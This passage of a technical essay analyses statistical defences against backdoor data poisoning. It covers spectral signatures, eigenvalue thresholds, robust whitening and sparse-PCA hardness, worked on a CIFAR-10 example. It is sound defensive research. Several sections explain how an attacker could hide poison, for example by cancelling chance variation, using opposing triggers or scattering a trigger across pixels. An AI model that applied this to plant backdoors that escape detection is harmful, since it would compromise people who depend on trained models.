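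However, significant eigenvalues often had mundane causes. In one African data set, a significant direction came from a few related individuals whom the researchers should have removed. In a medical study, another matched the laboratory plates used to process the samples. In an African-American data set with markers chosen to reveal ancestry, the test found dozens of significant directions that Patterson and colleagues did not believe had any genetic meaning. They also predicted that most large human data sets would show some detectable structure. Limpiti, Intarapanich and colleagues (2011), in *Study of large and highly stratified population datasets*, noted that nobody had adequately studied the test's false-alarm rate on large, complex data.

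Patterson and colleagues argue that a formal test makes sense in genetics because the theory of a freely mixing population predicts equal eigenvalues. In many other applications, they write, testing for an identity covariance "makes little sense". This seems to apply to network activations, since there is no reason to expect a clean deer class to vary equally in all directions. The correction for effective sample size would not solve this problem. In the example with variances of 0.9 and 1.1, it would raise the predicted edge to about 3.57, only about halfway to the true edge.

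The precedent supports using a significant test result as a reason to investigate. A geneticist who finds a significant direction looks for its cause, and a defender could do the same by inspecting the highest-scoring images. Automatically deleting data whenever the test is significant would be much riskier.

### Removing a fixed share

The spectral-signature algorithm needs no calibration, but it depends on the defender's guess at the number of poisoned examples. If the defender guesses 250 but the attacker has planted 500 images in one class, deleting 375 images (1.5 times the guess) leaves at least 125 poisoned ones, however good the scores are.

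As a compromise, a defender could delete examples only from classes that fail the eigenvalue test. If the false-alarm rate stayed at the calibrated 0.5% per class, a defender with a clean CIFAR-10 would lose about 19 images on average, instead of 3,750 from deleting 375 in every class. But they would still have to guess how many examples to delete after an alarm. The eigenvalue depends on ε and the shift only through the spike strength, so 250 poisoned examples with a shift of 6σ and 1,250 with a shift of 3σ both produce an eigenvalue of 3.89.

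Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, shows how other fixed shares can fail. One part of the paper's detection system flags the 10% of examples in each class with the highest spectral scores, whether or not the class is poisoned. Another part splits each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one if it makes up at most 35% of the class. The system classifies an example as poisoned only if both parts flag it.

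On clean CIFAR-10, the clustering step flagged no images in three of five runs, but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two. When Tamang poisoned 5% of the training set, the poison made up a third of the target class, and clustering caught 96% of the poisoned images. At 10%, the poison made up half of the class, so neither cluster was small enough to count as suspicious. The clustering step flagged no images, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

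The spectral scores were also close to useless at 10%. Their area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, was 0.545, where 0.5 is chance. A likely reason is that when half the class is poisoned, the overall mean lies midway between the two groups, so both have the same average squared projection. But for a given shift, the spike is strongest at ε = 0.5, because ε(1−ε) is largest there. An eigenvalue test might well have raised an alarm even though the scores could not identify the poisoned images.

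### Alarm levels taken from clean data

Several recent detectors set their thresholds by measuring clean examples, which avoids assuming equal variances. *DetectViT* (2026) detects triggered inputs to transformer-based image classifiers. It computes two scores for each input and sets each threshold three standard deviations from the mean, using 64 or 128 images the defender presumes clean. If the scores are Gaussian, this should give a false-alarm rate below 0.15%. With only 64 images, though, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 9%, which could double the rate.

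*TMT* (2026) monitors models that control robots. For one of its two scores, it records the score's maximum in each clean run and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of these maxima plus a margin. This approach makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the distribution. But both methods look for triggers while a model is in use, and neither tests an eigenvalue of the training data.

*Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) is closer to the theory. Its detector compares the eigenvalues of a language model's activations with the Marchenko–Pastur band as the model generates text, then passes several measures of the difference to a small recurrent network that classifies the output. The detector looks for false statements and unfamiliar inputs, not poison, and it learns its decision rule from examples instead of taking a cutoff from the Tracy–Widom law.

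Thresholds measured on clean data are reliable only if that data resembles whatever the defender wants to test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. Its published false-alarm rate came from models trained with a single recipe. When the researchers trained clean models at a quarter of the learning rate, two of them set off false alarms, scoring 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size in clean models removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. The threshold for Qwen, one of the language models in the study, is based on a single held-out clean model.

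## Worst-case guarantees when an adversary chooses the poisoned points

The 4.4σ threshold for the deer class assumes that poisoned examples scatter randomly around their mean, as clean ones do. An attacker who knows the defence could choose them more carefully and raise the threshold to about 6.1σ. Worst-case guarantees cover a much wider range of attacks, but they require a larger shift (about 11.2σ in the simplest result) or far more data than a class of 5,250 images. Many of them also apply only to the estimated mean, and a backdoor may work without moving the mean much.

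### What the adversary may choose

In Huber contamination, the data come from the mixture (1−ε)D + εN, where D is the clean distribution and N is any distribution the adversary chooses. N could be one cluster, many clusters or a single repeated point. But the adversary has to choose N without seeing the clean sample and can only add examples.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes two stronger models. In one, the adversary may replace D with any distribution within total variation distance ε of it, so they can remove clean examples as well as add bad ones. In the other, called strong contamination, the adversary looks at the n clean examples and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points.

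A backdoor attacker resembles the strong adversary in that they can see the training data and know how the defender will train the network. But they choose images, which the network then turns into representations. The attacker could train a copy of the network to predict those representations, but probably couldn't control them completely. Guarantees against strong contamination may therefore be more pessimistic than necessary.

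Every guarantee also needs an assumption about the clean data. If the clean data have variance at most σ² in every direction, a natural subgroup as large as the poison, making up a fraction ε of the clean data, can still lie about σ/√ε from the mean, which is 4.6σ for the deer class. If the clean data are Gaussian, the most extreme fraction ε lies only on the order of σ√log(1/ε) from the mean. These two distances account for most of the conditions and error rates below.

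### How an attacker can hide a spike

The 4.4σ calculation relies on random differences between the two groups. At the threshold, the shift contributes 19.5σ² to the squared distance between the two sample means, and chance differences across 4,096 dimensions contribute another 17.2σ². The eigenvalue leaves the band when the total passes 36.7σ².

Suppose the attacker arranges the poisoned examples so that the chance differences cancel and the two sample means differ only by Δ. The shift alone must then supply the 36.7σ², which raises the critical shift to 6.1σ. At a shift of 6σ, the spectral-signature filter would normally catch 239 of the 250 poisoned examples, but against this attacker it would, in the limit, do no better than random deletion.

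All 250 poisoned examples move by the same vector, which is about 4.1σ long (0.065σ per coordinate). This is small compared with each example's existing distance from the centre, about 64σ. In general, the squared critical shift grows by a factor of 1+√γ, so small classes are more vulnerable. With 500 clean and 25 poisoned examples, the critical shift would rise from 7.8σ to 15.3σ.

d'Orsi, Kothari and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse PCA*, prove a related result. They study the problem of finding a spike's direction when only a few of its coordinates are nonzero. One standard method computes the top right singular vector and keeps its largest entries. They show that an adversary can make the answer almost uncorrelated with the true direction by changing each entry of the data matrix by roughly σ/√n, ignoring logarithms. The attack works for spike strengths between about √γ and γ. It removes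 some of the noise along the spike's sample-side direction, so that the total variance there looks ordinary, and d'Orsi and colleagues compare this to whitening. Since γ is below 1 for the deer class, their range is empty there, and the rise to 6.1σ appears only when one keeps track of the constants.

Some algorithms resist this attack by computing a certificate, which is a proven upper bound on the variance that noise can have along any sparse direction. A small perturbation cannot change this bound by much. However, d'Orsi and colleagues give evidence that efficient robust algorithms cannot match the performance of the fragile algorithm for spikes above the BBP threshold. For weaker spikes, a robust algorithm already performs about as well as the best fragile ones.

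A defender should not treat 4.4σ as a security guarantee, although an attacker might find it hard in practice to cancel random variation in 4,096 coordinates by editing images.

### A lemma for data of any shape

Lemma 3.1 of Tran and colleagues makes no assumption about the shape of either group. It requires only that both have variance at most σ² in every direction and that

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

Some cut-off t then separates the clean and poisoned examples along the top eigenvector v. Less than a fraction ε of the clean examples project further than t from the overall mean, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples project closer than t.

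The proof begins by showing that v points roughly along the shift. By the formula for the covariance of a mixture, the variance along Δ is at least ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖². The variance along v must be at least as large, because v is the direction of greatest variance. But the scatter within the groups contributes at most σ² to it, and the rest comes from the distance between the group means along v. So

ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ σ² + ε(1−ε)⟨v,Δ⟩².

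The lemma's condition makes σ² at most ε‖Δ‖²/6. Substituting this and rearranging gives

⟨v,Δ⟩² ≥ (1 − 1/(6(1−ε)))‖Δ‖²,

which is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖² when ε is below one half.

By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction ε of any distribution's points lie more than σ/√ε from their mean in a given direction. The two means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v, so a cut-off between them can separate all but at most a fraction ε of each distribution's points.

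In the deer class, 6/ε is 126, so the required shift is √126 σ, or 11.2σ. The means are then at least 10.2σ apart along v. The cut-offs lie a distance t on either side of the overall mean, which is about 0.5σ from the clean mean in the direction of the poison. With t = 5.1σ, each group's mean is slightly more than 4.6σ from the nearer cut-off, so the constant 6 is only just large enough. For ε above about 5%, this argument needs a larger constant, because the overall mean moves towards the poison. Tran and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants.

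The lemma guarantees that at least 239 poisoned examples lie beyond the cut-off, but up to 238 clean ones could also lie there and have the highest scores. If 238 clean examples did, deleting the top 375 examples would remove only 137 poisoned ones, and the defender would have to delete 477 to be sure of removing 239.

| Condition | Shift in the deer class | What it assumes | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
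| BBP threshold | 4.4σ | Equal variances and random noise, with d and n growing in proportion | A separate eigenvalue and a nonzero overlap |
| Lemma 3.1 | 11.2σ | Variance at most σ² in every direction, and an exactly known covariance | A cut-off with fewer than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side |
| Finite-sample version of the lemma | 14.5σ | Also a bound on the length of each example, and n of order (d log n)/ε | The same for the sample, with probability at least 9/10 |

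The first two conditions both require ‖Δ‖² to exceed a constant times σ²/ε, where the constant is 6 in the lemma and about 0.93 for the BBP threshold. The BBP threshold of 4.4σ comes from having limited data and would fall to zero with unlimited examples. The lemma's 11.2σ would stay the same, because it allows for clean data whose distribution makes detection harder.

The deer class has too few examples for the finite-sample version to apply. If we ignore the unspecified constant, that version requires (d log n)/ε examples, which is about 740,000, or 140 times the number available.

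Lemma 3.1 also does not cover every attack that Huber contamination allows, because it assumes a limit on the poisoned group's variance. It does not apply to two triggers with opposite shifts either, because the shifts cancel and Δ is zero, although the top eigenvector might still reveal the poison.

### Robust estimates of the mean and covariance

Robust statistics places no restriction on the poisoned points, but it usually aims to estimate the mean or covariance of the clean data despite the contamination, rather than to identify the poisoned points.

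In one dimension, the median is a robust estimate of a Gaussian's mean. Taking the median of each coordinate works poorly in high dimensions, where the error can be of order ε√d even with unlimited data. For the deer class, ε√d is about 3σ. Better generalisations of the median existed, but computing them was intractable. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the first efficient algorithms appeared in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) and in independent work by Lai, Rao and Vempala.

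One of these algorithms is an iterated version of the spectral filter. It finds the direction of greatest variance, deletes examples that lie too far out along it and repeats until the variance looks normal. The formula for the covariance of a mixture explains why this protects the mean. If the poison moves the mean by a distance s = ε‖Δ‖, it adds at least

ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² = (1−ε)s²/ε

to the variance along the shift. This holds for any arrangement of the poisoned points, since scatter among them can only add more. If the filter stops when the excess variance is at most σ², the remaining poison can have moved the mean by only about √ε σ.

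*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017) proves the following guarantees against an adversary who sees the clean sample and has unlimited computing power. Each holds with probability at least 9/10. The last two columns leave out constants, and the last two rows also leave out logarithmic factors in the sample size.

| Clean data | Estimated quantity | Order of the error | Examples needed | In the deer class |
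|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | Mean | √ε σ | (d/ε) log d | 0.7 million |
| Sub-Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | Mean | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² | 1.8 million |
| Gaussian with mean zero | Covariance | ε log(1/ε) | d²/ε² | 7.4 billion |

A distribution is sub-Gaussian if its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian. The covariance error, measured in whitened coordinates, is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of Σ^(−1/2)Σ̂Σ^(−1/2) − I, where Σ is the true clean covariance and Σ̂ is the estimate.

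None of the errors grows with the dimension, and no method could reduce them much further. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that when two Gaussians have means that differ by order ε, an adversary can contaminate each one so that the resulting mixtures are identical, and then even unlimited data can't show which mean is the true one.

The main obstacle for a defender is the number of examples required. SPECTRE reduces the dimension before estimating the covariance, but even with 50 dimensions, d²/ε² is about 1.1 million examples. By the same formula, 5,250 examples are enough for only three dimensions. Better algorithms may not help much, because Hayase and colleagues cite a lower bound suggesting that no efficient method can work with substantially fewer than d² examples. A known method needs only on the order of d examples, but it takes exponential time.

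The filter can work well outside the conditions its guarantees cover, but it needs tuning. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a naive implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases, so they tuned its deletion thresholds on data. In synthetic tests, the tuned version's error stayed nearly constant as the number of dimensions rose into the hundreds. They also tested it on European genetic data, whose top two principal components roughly reproduce a map of Europe. Adding a few corrupted samples ruined the map, and the filter restored it.

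### A guarantee for robust whitening

In their paper on federated learning, Wang and colleagues give what they describe as the first theoretical justification for defences like SPECTRE. Unlike the guarantees for the mean, their Theorem 1 bounds the number of poisoned examples that survive.

They assume that the clean and poisoned representations are both Gaussian, and that after whitening with the clean covariance, the poisoned ones have variance at most ξ < 1 in every direction. They call this Huber contamination, but Huber's adversary could choose a non-Gaussian distribution.

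The theorem holds for any positive whole number m. If ε is small enough, n is at least of order d²/ε³ (ignoring logarithms), and the whitened shift satisfies

ρ ≥ c_m√(log(1/ε) + ξ),

then with probability 9/10 the filter reduces the poisoned fraction from ε to at most c′_m ε^m. (Wang and colleagues write α for ε.) The constants c_m and c′_m depend only on m, but the theorem does not give their values. If c′₃ were 1, choosing m = 3 would leave less than one poisoned example in the deer class.

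The proof starts from the robust covariance guarantee. After whitening with the estimated covariance, the clean covariance differs from the identity by an error of order ε log(1/ε), while the poison adds a spike of strength about ερ². The spike is much larger than the error if ρ² is much larger than log(1/ε). The Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far a perturbation can rotate an eigenvector, shows that the squared sine of the angle between the top eigenvector and the whitened shift is at most of order (log(1/ε)+ξ)²/ρ⁴. Finally, a Gaussian tail bound limits how many poisoned examples fall below the filter's cut-off. The proof covers a filter that scores examples by the top eigenvector alone, whereas SPECTRE's experiments used the quantum-entropy score with β = 4.

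For the deer class, √(log(1/ε)+ξ) is between 1.7 and 2.0. The dimension does not appear in this condition because the theorem requires so much data that sampling noise is negligible. With d = 4,096, d²/ε³ is about 155 billion. With 50 dimensions it is 23 million, and with one dimension it is 9,261, which is still more than the number of examples in the class. The theorem gives a reason to expect robust whitening to work with enough data, but it cannot explain why SPECTRE works on CIFAR-10, or with the 50 clients per round in Wang and colleagues' own federated experiments.

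### A backdoor that barely moves the mean

The guarantees for the mean imply that any poison a robust filter misses is harmless if the defender only wants to know the mean, but they do not rule out harm to other uses of the data.

In the deer class, shifting the 250 poisoned examples by 4.4σ moves the class mean by 0.21σ. The guarantee for data of bounded variance allows an error in the mean of order √ε σ, which is 0.22σ if the constant is 1. A filter could therefore leave in all 250 poisoned examples and still meet its guarantee. If two triggers shift examples in opposite directions, their effects on the mean can cancel completely.

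The backdoors that Tran and colleagues installed with 500 images had a fairly small effect on the mean representation. It moved by 6.2 in the bird class, where its length is 78.8, and by 7.3 in the cat class, where its length is 89.4. Tran and colleagues also tried robust optimisation methods, which use similar statistical tools to stop bad examples from reducing a model's accuracy, but these did not reliably detect the backdoor examples. This is unsurprising, since a backdoor affects inputs that contain the trigger, and a bound on average behaviour over clean data doesn't cover such inputs.

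Removing most of the poisoned examples addresses the problem more directly, but the defender still needs a guarantee that the remaining ones are too few to install a backdoor. Wang and colleagues derive one from earlier work on training with wrong labels. With ten classes and at most 1/36 of the training data poisoned, a two-layer network trained with early stopping labels triggered inputs correctly with high probability.

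The result assumes that clean images form tight clusters separated by more than the size of the trigger. An early-stopped network can then treat a triggered image as a member of its original cluster. These conditions matter because the 250 trucks made up only 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, well under 1/36, and still produced an 89% attack success rate in a deep network with ordinary training.

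### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that it is a mistake to think of poisoned examples as outliers. They say nobody can distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other images then tended to make the trained model classify them as cats. If photographers had instead happened to collect many pictures of cats in hats, and the resulting data set were identical, a detector that uses only the data would have to return the same result. It would therefore either flag the photographers' harmless data as poisoned or miss the attack.

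Some triggers arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball, and they cite work by Liu and colleagues showing that antlers push a CIFAR-10 model towards "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data, including small patches that work much like planted ones. Deer with visible antlers may also be one of the natural subgroups that produce their own spike.

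This argument rules out a universal detector, but it is weaker against particular attacks. Ordinary photo collection is very unlikely to produce 250 trucks labelled "deer" with the same pixel set to the same colour. But ruling that out requires an assumption about what natural images look like, which is Khaddaj and colleagues' point. I think a defender who wants a secure model shouldn't care where a trigger came from, since an adversary can also exploit naturally occurring features such as tennis balls. Ignoring a trigger's origin would not help someone who wants to find tampered data, though.

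Khaddaj and colleagues also identify the assumptions behind existing defences. Spectral methods assume that clean and poisoned examples separate in the network's representations, and an attacker who knows this can try to prevent the separation. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Certified defences, which prove that no attack below a certain size can succeed, assume that a model can do well using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can plant. Real data sets contain many useful but rare features, so these defences can guarantee protection only against small attacks if the model is to remain accurate.

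### Stating an assumption and testing it

If a defence must rely on assumptions, its designers can at least state and check them. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of training examples. They define a feature's strength as how much a model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set.

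The argument is that a successful backdoor has to be strong. The model does badly on triggered examples when it has seen none in training and well when it has seen them all, so its output must rise steeply at some point as it trains on more of them. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger.

To estimate feature strength, they trained 100,000 models per attack, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's output from the examples in its training set. They prove that if the formula is accurate enough and the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature, the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. Solving that problem exactly is intractable in general and requires knowing the number of poisoned examples. Their detector instead uses a local search, which the proof does not cover.

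They then tested the assumption on eight attacks. In seven, the estimated strengths separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly, with areas under the ROC curve of at least 0.97. In the eighth, where 5% of the training set was poisoned, the area was only 0.61. Half of the data already contained so many triggered images that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. A trigger's effect can rise steeply at one number of examples without doing so at the number being tested. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the area to 0.99.

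This check revealed a failure and its cause, but it used the true list of poisoned examples, which a real defender does not have.

After Khaddaj and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring examples and retrained their models, the models classified 83% to 85% of triggered test images correctly in all eight attacks. With their implementation of spectral signatures, accuracy on these images was about 85% for two clean-label attacks but only 13% to 31% for three of the four attacks with false labels. With SPECTRE, it ranged from 20% to 81% across the six attacks reported. A defence by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones, achieved at least 82% on seven attacks and 71% on the other, so a defence can also work without the strongest-feature assumption.

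## Triggers confined to few coordinates and the limits of efficient tests

The 4.4σ threshold for the deer class applies to tests based on the top eigenvalue. Other tests can detect weaker poison. If a trigger shifts only a few coordinates, a defender may be able to find it by checking each coordinate's variance. Searching every possible set of coordinates, or every possible group of poisoned examples, could reveal still weaker poison but would take far too long. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no fast test can match this search. A one-pixel trigger is easy to search for, so the conjecture matters little in that case.

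### Tests that use every eigenvalue

A spike too weak to affect the largest eigenvalue still slightly changes the rest of the spectrum. *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data* therefore calls the term "impossibility threshold" overly pessimistic. Its likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the observed eigenvalues would be with and without a spike. The test essentially sums ln(z−λ) over all the eigenvalues λ, where z = (1+ℓ)(1+γ/ℓ). When ℓ is just below the threshold, z is slightly above the noise band, so the eigenvalues near the band's upper edge count most.

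The paper also derives the best detection rate that any eigenvalue test can reach when the noise level is unknown. For a false-alarm rate a, it is

1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−a) − √(−½(ln(1−r) + r))), with r = ℓ²/γ,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. The likelihood-ratio test comes close to this limit. For the deer class and a 5% false-alarm rate, the formula gives 6% at a shift of 3σ, 12% at 4σ and 21% at 4.3σ. The rate tends to 100% at the threshold, but most of the rise comes in the last tenth of a σ.

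A defender would gain little from this test in practice. It sums tiny deviations from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution over 4,096 eigenvalues, and it assumes that clean data vary equally in all directions. Clean variances of 0.9 and 1.1, which were enough to invalidate the Tracy–Widom cutoffs, would change the sum much more than weak poison does.

### Searching for the poisoned group

Whether any test could do better depends on what the defender knows about the spike. In *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*, Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018) study this using Lucien Le Cam's concept of contiguity. Let P and Q be the distributions of clean and poisoned data, respectively, as the data sets grow. Q is contiguous to P if every event whose probability tends to zero under P also becomes vanishingly unlikely under Q. No test can then be reliable, because if its false-alarm rate tends to zero,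 its detection rate does too. Contiguity follows if the average of the squared likelihood ratio (dQ/dP)² under P stays bounded.

For Gaussian data with a spike that is equally likely to point in any direction, no test can reliably detect the spike below the BBP threshold, however long the test runs. But a poisoned class has more structure, because each example is either clean or poisoned. A defender with unlimited computing time could check every possible group of 250 examples for a mean implausibly far from the mean of the rest.

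Perry and colleagues prove a guarantee for exhaustive searches over a finite set of possible spikes. Swapping the roles of examples and dimensions makes it apply to a poisoned class, where the search succeeds if

2H(ε)/γ < b − ln(1+b), with b = ℓ/γ.

Here H(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1−ε) ln(1−ε), which measures how many groups there are to search. With 50 poisoned examples and 5,000 clean ones, the search requires a shift of 7.2σ, while the top eigenvalue requires 9.6σ. But the search would have to cover about 10¹²⁰ groups, so nobody could run it.

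With 250 poisoned examples, the same guarantee starts at 4.8σ, which is worse than the ordinary threshold, because the bound comes from a loose analysis of the search. In *Fundamental limits of low-rank matrix estimation*, Miolane (2017) proved an exact formula, conjectured by Lesieur and colleagues, for the smallest possible error in estimating a low-rank matrix from noisy data. For the deer class, the formula gives a limit of about 4.1σ. Unlimited computing time would therefore lower the critical shift by only about 0.3σ.

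The gain comes from the imbalance between the groups. *Rank-one matrix estimation* (2018) studies two communities in a graph and finds that spectral methods have the best possible threshold only if the smaller community makes up more than ½ − √(1/12), or about 21%, of the whole. Below that share, estimation is possible at much higher noise levels than spectral methods can handle. Solving Miolane's equations for a mixture with the deer class's aspect ratio gives a corresponding share of about 14%. The poison makes up less than 5% of the class, so spectral methods fall short of the best possible threshold, but only slightly.

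*Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* shows that clustering can also be possible below the spectral threshold when there are enough clusters of equal size. At the deer class's aspect ratio, the proven bounds show this for 28 or more clusters. In both cases, researchers doubt that a fast algorithm can succeed in this range below the threshold. *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* reports a conjecture that the spectral threshold is the limit for fast algorithms on Gaussian clusters.

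Non-Gaussian noise can make a spike easier to detect, without an exhaustive search. Perry and colleagues show this for a symmetric matrix made up of a spike plus independent noise entries with a known density p. Replacing each matrix entry w by −p′(w)/p(w) before computing the eigenvalues lowers the detection threshold unless the noise is Gaussian. In one of their simulations, with bimodal noise and a spike at 90% of the usual critical strength, an eigenvalue left the band only after this replacement. Activations are often far from Gaussian, so a defender might gain something from a similar step. But the theorem doesn't cover activations, because they depend on one another and the defender would have to estimate their density from data that may contain poison.

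### Sparse principal component analysis

In sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the direction of the spike has at most k nonzero coordinates out of d. A defender who knows this can ignore most directions, which reduces the noise a test has to overcome.

Along any one direction chosen in advance, the sample variance of clean data differs from 1 by something of order 1/√n. If a test takes the maximum over M substantially different directions, chance alone will raise that maximum to about 1 + √(log M/n). In the full space, log M is of order d, which gives √(d/n), the familiar √γ. There are far fewer sparse directions. A defender can choose the k coordinates in at most dᵏ ways, so log M is only of order k log d. A spike should therefore be detectable once its strength ℓ is of order

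√(k log d/n).

*Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2013) makes this argument rigorous. Its test computes the largest eigenvalue of every k × k block of the covariance matrix and takes the maximum. Berthet and Rigollet prove that no test can improve on this one by more than a constant factor, provided k is well below √d.

The trouble is the number of blocks. With d = 10,000 and k = 9, there are nearly 3 × 10³⁰ of them.

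The simplest fast alternative is diagonal thresholding, which Johnstone and Lu proposed. It looks only at the diagonal of the covariance matrix, where each entry is the sample variance of one coordinate. A spike of strength ℓ, spread evenly over k coordinates, raises each of their variances by ℓ/k. Chance raises the largest of d clean variances by something of order √(log d/n). The spike stands out if ℓ/k is larger than that, so ℓ must be of order

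k√(log d/n).

This is √k times the statistical limit because diagonal thresholding ignores the covariances between the affected coordinates, which also contain evidence of the spike.

Berthet and Rigollet also analyse a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the search over blocks with a convex optimisation problem. A computer can solve this problem in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the data size. Although the relaxation also uses the off-diagonal entries, its guarantee has the same order as the diagonal method's.

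With 10,000 dimensions, 5,000 examples and all unknown constants set to one, the limits are as follows.

| Affected coordinates k | Statistical limit | Limit of known fast sparse methods | Ordinary PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
| 33 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 2.1 | 1.41 |

At k = 9, a fast sparse method can detect a spike less than a third as strong as ordinary PCA needs. This advantage disappears at about k = 33. At k = 50, a defender is better off using the top eigenvalue, although an exhaustive search could in principle detect a spike about a fifth as strong as PCA needs.

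Setting the constants to one is optimistic. For k = 9 and error rates of 5%, Berthet and Rigollet's guarantee for the exhaustive test starts at a spike of 0.72 instead of 0.13. For the diagonal method, the largest of 10,000 clean variances would typically be about 1.08 by chance, while a spike of 0.39 raises each affected variance to only 1.043. The method would therefore need a somewhat stronger spike than the table suggests. The table is more reliable for how the limits grow with k than for their exact values.

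### The planted clique problem

Failing to find a better fast method doesn't prove that none exists. The evidence that none exists comes from a problem about graphs. In a random graph on N points, each pair is joined with probability one half. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another, and the largest one in such a graph has about 2 log₂ N points. An adversary may then choose K points and join every pair of them. The planted clique problem is to tell whether this has happened.

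With N = 10,000 points, the largest natural clique has about 27, so a clique of 40 would be clear evidence of planting. But finding it seems to require checking an enormous number of subsets. Simple methods work once the planted clique's size K is somewhat larger than √N, here 100. Each member then has about K/2 extra connections, enough to stand out against the normal variation of about √N/2. Counting connections this way is the graph version of diagonal thresholding and has the same weakness, since it looks at each point on its own.

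The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm works when K is much smaller than √N. Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, list many failed attempts, including spectral algorithms and semidefinite relaxations. Researchers have also proved that some broad families of algorithms fail, including statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages.

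Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, connected this conjecture to sparse PCA by a reduction. Their fast, randomised procedure converts a graph with a planted clique into data with a sparse spike, and a graph without one into noise. Anyone with a fast test for spikes well below k√(log d/n) could therefore apply it to the converted data and detect cliques that no fast algorithm can detect if the conjecture is true.

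*Computational barriers in minimax submatrix detection* (2013) points out a limitation of their result. The data no longer need to be Gaussian, so the reduction rules out only fast tests that work for a whole range of distributions. It might not rule out a fast test designed for Gaussian data. In *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components*, Wang, Berthet and Samworth (2014) extended the argument from detecting a spike to estimating its direction. They needed only the weaker assumption that identifying the whole clique is hard, which could be true even if detecting it were easy.

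Later reductions did produce Gaussian data, but their bounds are weaker. One of them rules out fast tests only for spikes weaker than about k²/n, which is 0.016 at k = 9 and n = 5,000. Even much stronger spikes are statistically impossible to detect at these values, so the bound does not show a gap between what fast tests and unrestricted tests can detect.

Brennan and Bresler traced the loss to the fact that these reductions all turned the rows of the graph's adjacency matrix directly into data points. A clique shows up in both the rows and the columns of that matrix, but a sparse spike affects only some columns of a data set, since the data points are independent, so the reductions lost much of the structure. Brennan and Bresler instead turn the graph into a sample covariance matrix, in which a sparse spike does affect both rows and columns, and then generate data points from it.

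With this reduction, they show that very sparse problems remain hard even under a much weaker conjecture. Suppose someone refuted the usual conjecture by finding a fast algorithm for cliques of size N^0.4. As long as cliques smaller than some fixed power N^α remained hard, the barrier for sparse PCA would stay the same when k is much smaller than n^(α/3). This makes the barrier more credible, but the range of k it covers is narrow. Even with α = ½, n^(α/3) is only about 4 when n = 5,000.

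For less sparse problems, Brennan and Bresler use the usual conjecture and a different reduction, adapted from one of the earlier ones. Combined with an earlier result for spikes with more than about √n nonzero coordinates, this reduction gives lower bounds that match the best known algorithms at every level of sparsity, up to logarithmic factors. These bounds apply to a slight variant of the Gaussian model.

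### What "hard" means

Finding the best k × k block of an arbitrary matrix is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. Berthet and Rigollet explain that this doesn't prove the defender's problem is hard, because the defender faces a random covariance matrix and needs a method that works on most such matrices. Some problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. The reductions therefore start from a conjecture about average cases, which NP-hardness alone does not imply.

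The results are also asymptotic. They describe how running time grows with the size of the data, so they can't show that a particular computer would be unable to detect a trigger in a particular class of 5,250 images.

More importantly for a defender, the hardness results assume that the k coordinates could be anywhere. A real trigger often has a shape, such as a 3 × 3 patch, which covers 27 coordinates in a colour image. There are about 3 × 10²¹ ways to choose nine pixels from the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image, but only 900 positions for a 3 × 3 patch. A computer can check the covariance at all 900 almost instantly. To benefit from the hardness results, an attacker would have to scatter the trigger over many pixels in a pattern the defender couldn't guess.

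### Triggers in pixels and in hidden layers

The single-pixel trigger in the deer class is in the easy regime. It affects three coordinates out of 3,072, one for each colour channel. With 5,250 images and the constants set to one, the statistical limit is 0.07 and the limit for fast methods is 0.12, so an attacker has hardly any gap to exploit. A defender could check all 1,024 pixels one by one.

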